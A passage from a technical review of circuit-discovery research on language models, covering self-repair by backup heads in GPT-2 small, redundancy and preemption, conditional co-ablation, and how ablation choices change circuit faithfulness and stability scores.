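Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values to get this figure, and they treat it as a rough guide. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

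The ablation method affects this kind of repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling factor fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Zeroing a helpful head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Individual neurons can also hide part of a head's effect. If a neuron subtracts 0.7 from a logit for every 1 that a head adds, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

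Rushing and Nanda also speculate that models have backups because each layer mainly reduces the error left by earlier layers, so a later head supplies whatever an ablated head no longer does. In support, they found that the backup name movers of GPT-2 small also copy names on other text, without any ablation. The backups also copied names on the indirect-object task when they received the same residual stream as the regular name movers. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't cover every head.

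Imperfect repair may not matter much for circuit discovery. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they can stay at the top of the ranking even if ablation understates those effects. This argument is weaker when the repair is almost complete, as it is for the name movers.

### Either part or both

Two simple formulas show what happens when the repair is complete. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two components, both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If either component is enough to produce the answer, the output is

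$$y = a + b - ab$$

and if the answer needs both, it is $y = ab$. Each formula gives 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

When either component is enough, noising $a$ sets it to 0 in the clean run, where $b$ is still 1, so the output stays at 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Denoising $a$ sets it to 1 in the corrupted run, where $b$ is 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. When both components are necessary, the gradient is $b$ and all of these results reverse. The table also includes two components that each add half of the output.

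| Measurement | Either is enough: $a + b - ab$ | Both are needed: $ab$ | Each adds half: $(a + b)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from noising $a$ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gain from denoising $a$ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Gradient in the clean run | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gradient in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average gradient as $a$ and $b$ move together | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Loss from noising $a$ and $b$ together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

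The gradient estimates of the single patches are exact here because each formula is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. For the redundant pair, attribution patching from the clean run gives 0, and so does activation patching. A second-order correction adds nothing, since there is no curvature in $a$ alone. Integrated gradients that change only $a$ also give 0, because the slope is 0 along the whole path. A more accurate estimate of the single-component effect therefore can't reveal the redundancy.

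EAP-IG avoids this by blending the whole input, so that both activations change. When $a = b = t$, the slope is $1 - t$ if either component is enough and $t$ if both are needed. Both slopes average ½ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. With the usual five steps, which include the clean end but not the corrupted end, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. In a real network, the two activations would not rise this evenly.

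An averaged gradient can therefore find both components. A score of ½ doesn't show how they work together, but comparing noising with denoising does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* distinguishes OR, AND and ADDER gates in circuits, which correspond to the three formulas in the table. According to Gong and colleagues, the paper shows that standard discovery methods can omit OR-like paths, and it combines noising with denoising to recover them.

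### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the same problem. Under one natural definition, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so neither of two independently sufficient causes counts. In overdetermination, both causes are active, as when two people shout a warning at the same moment and a driver stops. In preemption, one cause acts and the other would act only if the first failed, as with a hospital's mains supply and its backup generator. Removing only the generator or cutting only the mains leaves the lights on.

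Preemption is harder to detect by patching. An overdetermining component is active on the clean prompt, so researchers can save its activation and use it for denoising, but a standby component has nothing to save. Let the output be $y = a + c$, with a standby component

$$c = (1 - a)\,s$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains the information that $c$ needs, and 0 otherwise. On the clean prompt, $c$ is 0 because $a$ is 1. On the corrupted prompt, $c$ is 0 because the information is missing. Noising and denoising both replace 0 with 0. Even EAP-IG gives a score of 0, because it multiplies the average gradient by the change in $c$'s activation. To detect $c$, researchers have to set $a$ to 0 on the clean prompt, which raises $c$ to 1, and then ablate $c$ as well. Only then does the output fall to 0.

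McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that compensates after an ablation. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's framework of actual causality may help. Roughly, a component counts as a cause if the outcome depends on it when some other parts of the system are held at the values they actually had. If $c$ stays at its actual value of 0, ablating $a$ takes the output from 1 to 0, so $a$ counts as the cause. When $a$ and $b$ are each enough to produce the output, holding $b$ at its actual value of 1 still hides the effect of $a$, and the output changes only if both are ablated.

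The name movers seem to be a mixture of the two cases, because the backup heads already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, but their contribution triples when the name movers are removed.

### Removing the primary heads first

Gong and colleagues turn this reasoning into a search method, conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter more after a known part of the circuit has gone. It works as follows:

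1. Choose a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining head $u$ alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate $S$, then ablate each $u$ as well, and record how the logits change from their values with only $S$ ablated.
4. Rank the heads by how much the size of the change has grown.

With $z$ for the logits and a subscript for the ablated heads, the score is

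$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}})$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. Logit changes for plausible tokens therefore count most, and the method doesn't require specifying the right answer.

When either component is enough, removing $a$ raises the effect of $b$ from 0 to 1. When both are needed, removing $a$ lowers it from 1 to 0. The effect of an irrelevant component stays at 0. Gong and colleagues use the same "either is enough" formula to prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score built from these quantities could distinguish them. With several primary heads, the change in $u$'s effect includes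 its interactions with every subset of them, so the subsets don't need to be tested separately.

The main test was to find the eight documented backups among the 141 heads that are not regular name movers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Effect of each head | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
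| Estimated by attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Estimated with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

A version of EAP-IG run on the intact model scored 0.581. Gradient estimates do nearly as well as exact ablations when both compare the two states, so almost all of the improvement comes from that comparison.

Which heads are removed also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the ones most like the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing one of the 16 closest sets instead of the name movers gave an area of only 0.40 on average.

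These results look weaker when the ranking is used as a shortlist, since only four of the method's top eight heads and six of its top 20 are documented backups. Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favours any method that does the same. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five heads using only measurements from the intact model. On that set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

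Measurements on the intact model can also find these backups. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the recipient's name scored 0.96, although this requires knowing what name movers do. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93. These results are consistent with the proof, which concerns perfectly dormant components, because the real backups show some detectable activity.

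To test which heads produce the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with large variation between samples. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads lowered it by 1.36, even though none of them is a documented backup. Heads outside the backup class evidently produce much of the repair, which is consistent with the 1.17 rise in their direct effects.

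The selected heads also made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 with the method's eight heads added. Choosing eight heads only for their large effects after the removal reduced the difference to 0.18. However, ablating those heads resembled ablating the documented backups less closely than ablating the method's heads did, judging by the change in the model's output. A small difference therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads.

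Evidence from other tests is weaker. In 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, the scores were positively correlated with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads their method chose did more additional damage than random heads in every model, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. GradDrop reached 6.9 times without removing any heads first.

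### Repair as standing opposition

A head whose effect grows after an ablation has not necessarily switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. An ablation tests only one altered value of the signal, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on at some threshold from one that responds in proportion. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

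In their main task, models judged statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in a single attribute. In each of four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they found a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

To vary this signal, let $m$ be the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its activation on the partner statement minus that on the current one. The dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

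$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal activation, at 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has its partner's activation. Suppose the activation is 6 on the current statement and 2 on its partner. Then $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4, so a dose of 0.5 sets the activation to 5. Zero ablation is meant to remove the signal, but here it sets the activation to 0, a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength.

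At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component $r$ supports the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, where the core had the opposite dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. Their law states that this contribution is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens, and the component is called a counterweight. A component with a positive slope is called a relay.

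For one neuron in Gemma, the fitted line on true statements is roughly −0.33 − 0.73$\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the dose of the signal. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), which opposes the right verdict. Its contribution rises to −0.33 when the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$) and to +0.40 when the signal is reversed ($\lambda = -1$). An ablation at dose 0 would therefore show a rise of 0.73 and make the neuron look like a backup, although it still opposes the right verdict at that dose.

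The four-model test covered neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 passed, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Each passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, which doesn't by itself show that the response follows a straight line.

Ahmad and colleagues tested for a straight-line relationship by fitting lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measuring the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance in these held-out values, depending on the model. But joining neighbouring measurements predicted them with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, so the true responses curve slightly. The responses flatten out outside the range from −1 to 1.

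Components whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but the weights do not predict the slope's sign. Rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the share Rushing and Nanda had estimated for their heads on ordinary text.

The law could also explain why earlier experiments were noisy. Resample ablation with a balanced set of true and false statements gives some prompts a dose near 1, which changes little, and others a dose near −1, which reverses the signal. The average response therefore combines the effects of very different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used, so this explanation is untested on that text.

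Ahmad and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit and related work lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127, for backup head 11.2. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had almost flat responses. The remaining head, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also controlled 10.7, because 10.7 carries much of the signal to 11.10.

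Only four of the seven heads that followed the law (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) are among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed. Of the other four on that list, two were flat, and 9.0 and 9.7 could not respond because they are in the same layer as the core. The other three heads that followed the law were 10.7, the regular name mover 10.0, and 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup although it isn't on the original list.

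Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim to doses between −1 and 1, and their main experiments cover one task and one position in the prompt. They also say that their results don't rule out components that have no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe a dormant branch that becomes active when the name movers fail, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe the release of opposition that was already there. A linear response doesn't settle which account is right. The standby component $c = (1 - a)s$ also responds linearly as $a$ falls from 1 to 0, with a negative slope, so it would count as a counterweight under the dose law's definition, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model and never opposes the answer.

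A component's contribution in the intact model is more informative than the slope. It is negative if the component opposes the answer, and zero or slightly positive if the component is a backup. The eight documented backups together add 0.57 to the logit difference, which fits a backup better. However, that figure covers only direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues measure total effects, which could have the opposite sign.

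The accounts agree more on how the backup response changes as the name movers weaken. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers a quarter at a time and measured how much ablating a backup head then lowered the logit difference. The average drop across eight backup heads rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal and show no sign of a threshold, although averaging could hide thresholds in individual heads.

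The results differ most clearly for head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are zeroed. In the other experiment, its slope of −0.012 was not significantly different from zero, but that experiment swapped the activations of only two name movers and left 10.0 free to respond. Both results could therefore be right. Nobody has yet run both measurements on this head with the same intervention.

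Each account may explain part of the circuit's recovery. Head 10.7 fits the standing opposition account well, since it normally lowers the logits of names. The documented backups already push the output slightly towards the right name before the ablation and push it further afterwards, so their change is hard to describe as a release of opposition.

### What joint ablation costs

Under either account, adding up the effects of single ablations doesn't predict the effect of removing several heads. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, ablating the three name movers together lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

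Finding such groups by testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Once the intact model's output is available, conditional co-ablation needs only 283 more runs over the prompts, two for each candidate head and one with only the name movers removed. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. The gradient version should take much less compute, because plain attribution patching needs only a forward and a backward pass in each state.

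This saving depends on knowing which heads to remove first. The method still scored 0.94 with only one of the three name movers in the set, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score to 0.74. Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find the right set, because the individual effects of the three name movers add up to only 0.30 of a logit difference of 2.57. Gong and colleagues took their primary set from Wang and colleagues, who had found those heads by tracing direct paths to the output.

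## One task in GPT-2 small under many analysis settings

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To get that figure, they had to choose what to ablate, which values to substitute, which prompts to use and how to average the results. Different choices can give the same circuit a different score, or lead a search to a different circuit and so to a different explanation of the model.

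### Rescoring a published circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier papers that tested parts of a model by ablation and found that no two used the same protocol. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, changing the protocol step by step. The paper presents most of these results as plots, and the accompanying post of the same title adds some of the numbers.

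| Change to the protocol | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate every edge outside the circuit, instead of whole heads | Close to 150% on average, compared with the published 87% |
| Substitute activations from single prompts, instead of averages | Lower, though the difference is not statistically significant when ablating edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
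| Average the substitute activations over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only BABA sentences, instead of only ABBA sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts, instead of dividing one average by another | Higher |

The change from heads to edges matters because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads joined by particular edges, but tested it by ablating only the heads outside it. This left every connection between the remaining heads in place, including some that aren't in the circuit. For example, the name movers could still receive input directly from the previous-token heads. Ablating these extra edges as well raised the score, so on balance they must lower the logit difference. With only its specified edges, the circuit produces a much larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the full model does.

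The number of reference prompts also affects the score, though less obviously. The post reports that averaging over about four of the sentences with unrelated names reproduces the 87%, and that larger samples give higher scores. Miller and colleagues suggest that an average over a few sentences still reflects the particular names in them, which makes the model favor particular wrong answers. The small sample may have been an accident, because the published code divides the requested number of sentences among the 15 templates.

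The order of averaging can change the result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The post calls the average of percentages the more natural measure, but a few prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate it. If the model's logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 10,000%, and some of the real prompts scored higher.

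Even without these extremes, the middle half of scores on individual prompts can span as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit may match the model on average only because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the same weakness by searching for the circuit's worst prompts.

Miller and colleagues found similar fragility in a Pythia-2.8B circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit could still pick the right sport when they replaced the activations outside it with averages, but never did when they used activations from an athlete in another sport. Averages don't strongly favour any sport, so even a fully ablated model is right about a third of the time, whereas activations from a single athlete push the output towards that athlete's sport. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted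 to locate where the model recalls the fact. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods, so their conclusion may still hold even though the circuit scored zero with the other athlete's activations.

### What the circuit still has to do

The circuit doesn't need to compute whatever the substitute values already supply. When the substitute is an average over indirect-object sentences with other names, it still indicates that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. When the substitute is zero, the circuit also has to produce the preference for a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers specify the ablation and the metric.

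The term "mean ablation" is incomplete because it does not specify which text the mean is taken over. A commenter on the post pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would remove the task's context about as well as zeros do, and one of the researchers agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

The clearest case comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries information about position that the program needs. This information is the same for every input, so zero ablation breaks the program, but resample ablation, which substitutes activations from other inputs, changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with resample ablation, so their methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues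 used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and adapted all three search methods to work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The direction of the intervention also changes the test. Researchers can ablate everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt, or restore the circuit's clean activations on a corrupted prompt. When they restore whole components, clean information can also reach the output through components and edges outside the circuit, so a high score doesn't show that the circuit can work alone.

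Only some of the choices in a protocol depend on what researchers want to explain, such as whether the circuit must produce the preference for a name. Other choices are better whatever the question: an average over hundreds of sentences is a less noisy estimate than an average over four, and researchers who claim that particular edges matter should ablate the other edges.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a principled way to choose the value that replaces an ablated component's output. They argue that ablation does damage by deleting what the component conveyed about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also do damage by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing.

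Suppose a component outputs 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and the model's output is this number. Resample ablation gives the right number half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, for an average squared error of 2. If the component is set to 0 instead, the output is always off by 1, for an average squared error of 1. Neither substitute contains any information about the current prompt, so the extra error under resample ablation comes from spoofing.

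Mean ablation can mislead too. Suppose the output is instead the *square* of the component's activation. The activation is either 1 or −1, so the output is always 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, a value it never takes, and the output falls to 0. Setting the activation to a constant 1 would have left the output unchanged, which shows that the output doesn't depend on the activation's sign.

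Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them, in these experiments by KL divergence. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the average activation and adjust $a$ by gradient descent to reduce the damage. Any method that picks its substitute independently of the prompt does at least as much damage as the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, does the average damage of many constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

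On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation of a typical component in GPT-2 small did 11% as much damage as zero ablation. It did 18% as much damage as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, both using other prompts from the same task. Much of the damage measured with the other three methods may therefore be spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also changes how the hand-found circuit compares with circuits found by search. Under the other ablation methods, searches found circuits that had fewer edges than the hand-found one and diverged 84% to 85% less from the model. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size diverged only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, arguing that the researchers who built the circuit by hand understood the mechanism and probably included the important parts. But that argument assumes the hand-found circuit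 is good, which is one of the things a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

The fitted constants also contribute to a circuit's score. Gradient descent chooses them to make the remaining circuit match the model on this task, so they can supply anything that is the same for every prompt, including a preference for names. Optimal ablation is therefore well suited to studying how the circuit chooses between two names, but a high score doesn't show that the circuit can produce the preference for a name. Optimal ablation also requires fitting new constants for every candidate circuit, which makes it impractical for ACDC and EAP. Li and Janson instead developed a search that learns the edges and the constants together.

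### Corruption and metric in the search for heads

The protocol affects the results from the first step of a search, when researchers measure the effects of single heads. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject in indirect-object sentences, either by replacing it with the recipient's name or by adding random noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the same metric, they detected different heads under the two corruptions. All of these heads belong to the published circuit, but the searches missed most of its name movers.

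When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the recipient's name and the first mention of the subject, almost every version of the search found all three name movers. Corrupting the names where they first appear reveals the heads that handle the names themselves, while corrupting the repeated name reveals those that track which name is repeated and where.

Noise can also disrupt the mechanism under study. After noise, the name movers' attention to the recipient fell from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 they placed on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the full logit difference after a name replacement (a normalized effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

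They also recommend the logit difference over probability, because a probability can't fall below zero. After a name replacement, the model still gave the original recipient a probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff for detecting a harmful head was −0.027. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022, so the search by probability missed it, but the search by logit difference found it. When all the names were unrelated, the recipient's probability was only 0.0005, and the search by probability missed both negative name movers.

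### Repeating a search with other prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuits found by EAP-IG change when only the prompts vary. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 10, the index is 10/30 ≈ 0.33.

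The table gives the average index for the indirect-object task. "Resampled" means drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so each repeats some prompts and omits others.

| Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In GPT-2 small, circuits found from new or rephrased sentences were therefore very similar. Oddly, resampling the same sentences changed the circuits more and also made them worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' answers differed from the model's on 66% of prompts after resampling, compared with 15% for new datasets. Resampled datasets contain fewer distinct prompts, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The low overlap for the Llama models may therefore partly have another cause.

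Méloux and colleagues trace some of the instability to variation in the scores of single edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge often varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. An estimate based on many prompts can still be precise, since averaging over 100 prompts reduces the variation tenfold. But selection either keeps or drops each edge, so even a small error can change the circuit when an edge's score is near the cutoff.

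Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the sentences. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, EAP-IG with mean ablation gave a circuit of 28 edges. Using corrupted-prompt activations instead of mean ablation, and the median score over prompts instead of the sum, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet the output of each differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. Overlap was similarly low on the indirect-object task, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so that comparison mostly shows that the circuits were poor.

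The variation between circuits also has limits. When Méloux and colleagues changed several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might therefore reveal a stable core.

They suggest reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small score 0.67, which would be below that minimum.

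### Thousands of protocols for one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many more choices together, again for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The planned grid combined seven search objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corruption, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of prompts. Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so they weren't combined with the different kinds of corruption, which left 18,480 protocols. Each option came from a published implementation, and the searches used EAP and integrated-gradient methods from Miller and colleagues' library. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

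One search objective failed because of an error in the library, which left 15,840 protocols. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits, and the median Jaccard index between pairs was only 0.04.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an index of only 0.001. About four in five pairs combine circuits of different sizes, based on the numbers Mahale gives for each size. The overlap is still far above chance. The average index is 0.14, compared with an expected 0.003 for two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size.

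### From a circuit to a regulatory statement

Mahale wanted to test whether circuits could serve as legal evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including a description of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". If a company filed a circuit as part of this description, a second analyst using the same model and software should be able to produce a compatible one.

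A fixed program therefore turned every circuit into a short statement. The main version gives the layers where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The table shows the percentage of the 7,561 protocols that led to each statement.

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3 | 0.5 | 41.1 |
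| Middle layers | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Late layers | 28.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

The two most common statements contradict each other, since one locates the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Mahale measures this disagreement by the "flip rate", the probability that two different protocols lead to different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of protocols that lead to statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. The flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have been much higher than 89%.

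This figure depends on how much detail the statement includes. Two circuits with no edges in common still count as agreeing if both are sparse and concentrated in late layers. More detailed statements reveal more of the differences between circuits. The flip rate was 57.3% when the statement gave only the layers, 73.2% when it also gave the size, and 76.8% in the most detailed version, which has 12 possible statements. Another set of statements, written for people affected by an automated decision, starts from the part of the prompt that the circuit uses. Its simplest version has only two possible statements and had a flip rate of 39.5%.

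The categories for layers and circuit size are Mahale's own translation of the law, since the provisions Mahale quotes mention neither. Descriptions of what the components compute might vary more between analysts than these categories do, or less. But moving the boundaries between the size categories made little difference, with flip rates of 70% to 77%.

Mahale proposes that a statement should be suitable for filing only if a large enough share of defensible protocols lead to it. No statement met even the loosest standard in the plan, 80%. The most common statement had a share of 41.1% in the main version and 72.9% in the simplest one. The proposal also requires the company to list the protocols it considers defensible, with a citation for each option. A company could still improve its result by listing fewer protocols, so a regulator would have to check the list.

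### Holding settings and size fixed

If regulators standardized one setting and let analysts choose the others, the disagreement would remain high unless regulators also standardized circuit size.

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
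| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

All the other settings still vary when the sample of prompts is fixed, so the small effect of fixing it doesn't mean that resampling is harmless. The table also doesn't show the effect of fixing several settings at once, as analysts would by following the same published method. Combinations of ablation and corruption accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), so fixing both might reduce the flip rate much more than fixing either alone.

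Circuit size also explains much of the contradiction between early and late layers. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which the counts suggest was "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 protocols that led to it. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the model's edges, so few researchers would offer it as an explanation.

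But leaving out the two largest sizes also raises the flip rate between circuits of equal size, from 27.5% to about 45%, as Mahale's figures imply. The 27.5% includes many pairs of these huge circuits, which always agree.

With size held fixed, random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the circuits that the searches found, so the searches extract some information about where the behaviour is located. Their advantage is clear for circuits of up to 200 edges. At 10 edges, for example, the flip rate was 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. At 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones, but only because they include nearly every component and so lead to nearly the same statement each time. For this reason, pooling all sizes reverses the comparison, with flip rates of 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones.

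### Whether different circuits behave alike

Circuits with few edges in common could still be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. They should then succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale found that two circuits agreed on whether a prompt was easy or hard, in the sense that both got it right or both got it wrong, 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

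$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa was only 0.015, which implies that chance alone would give about 59.7%. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they are rival explanations of the model. The smallest circuits, which have 10 edges and make up a third of the results, answered only about 51% of prompts correctly. If a correct answer means preferring the recipient to the subject, this is no better than guessing, and guesses would not agree more often than chance. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so they made too few errors to reveal much about whether they share a mechanism.

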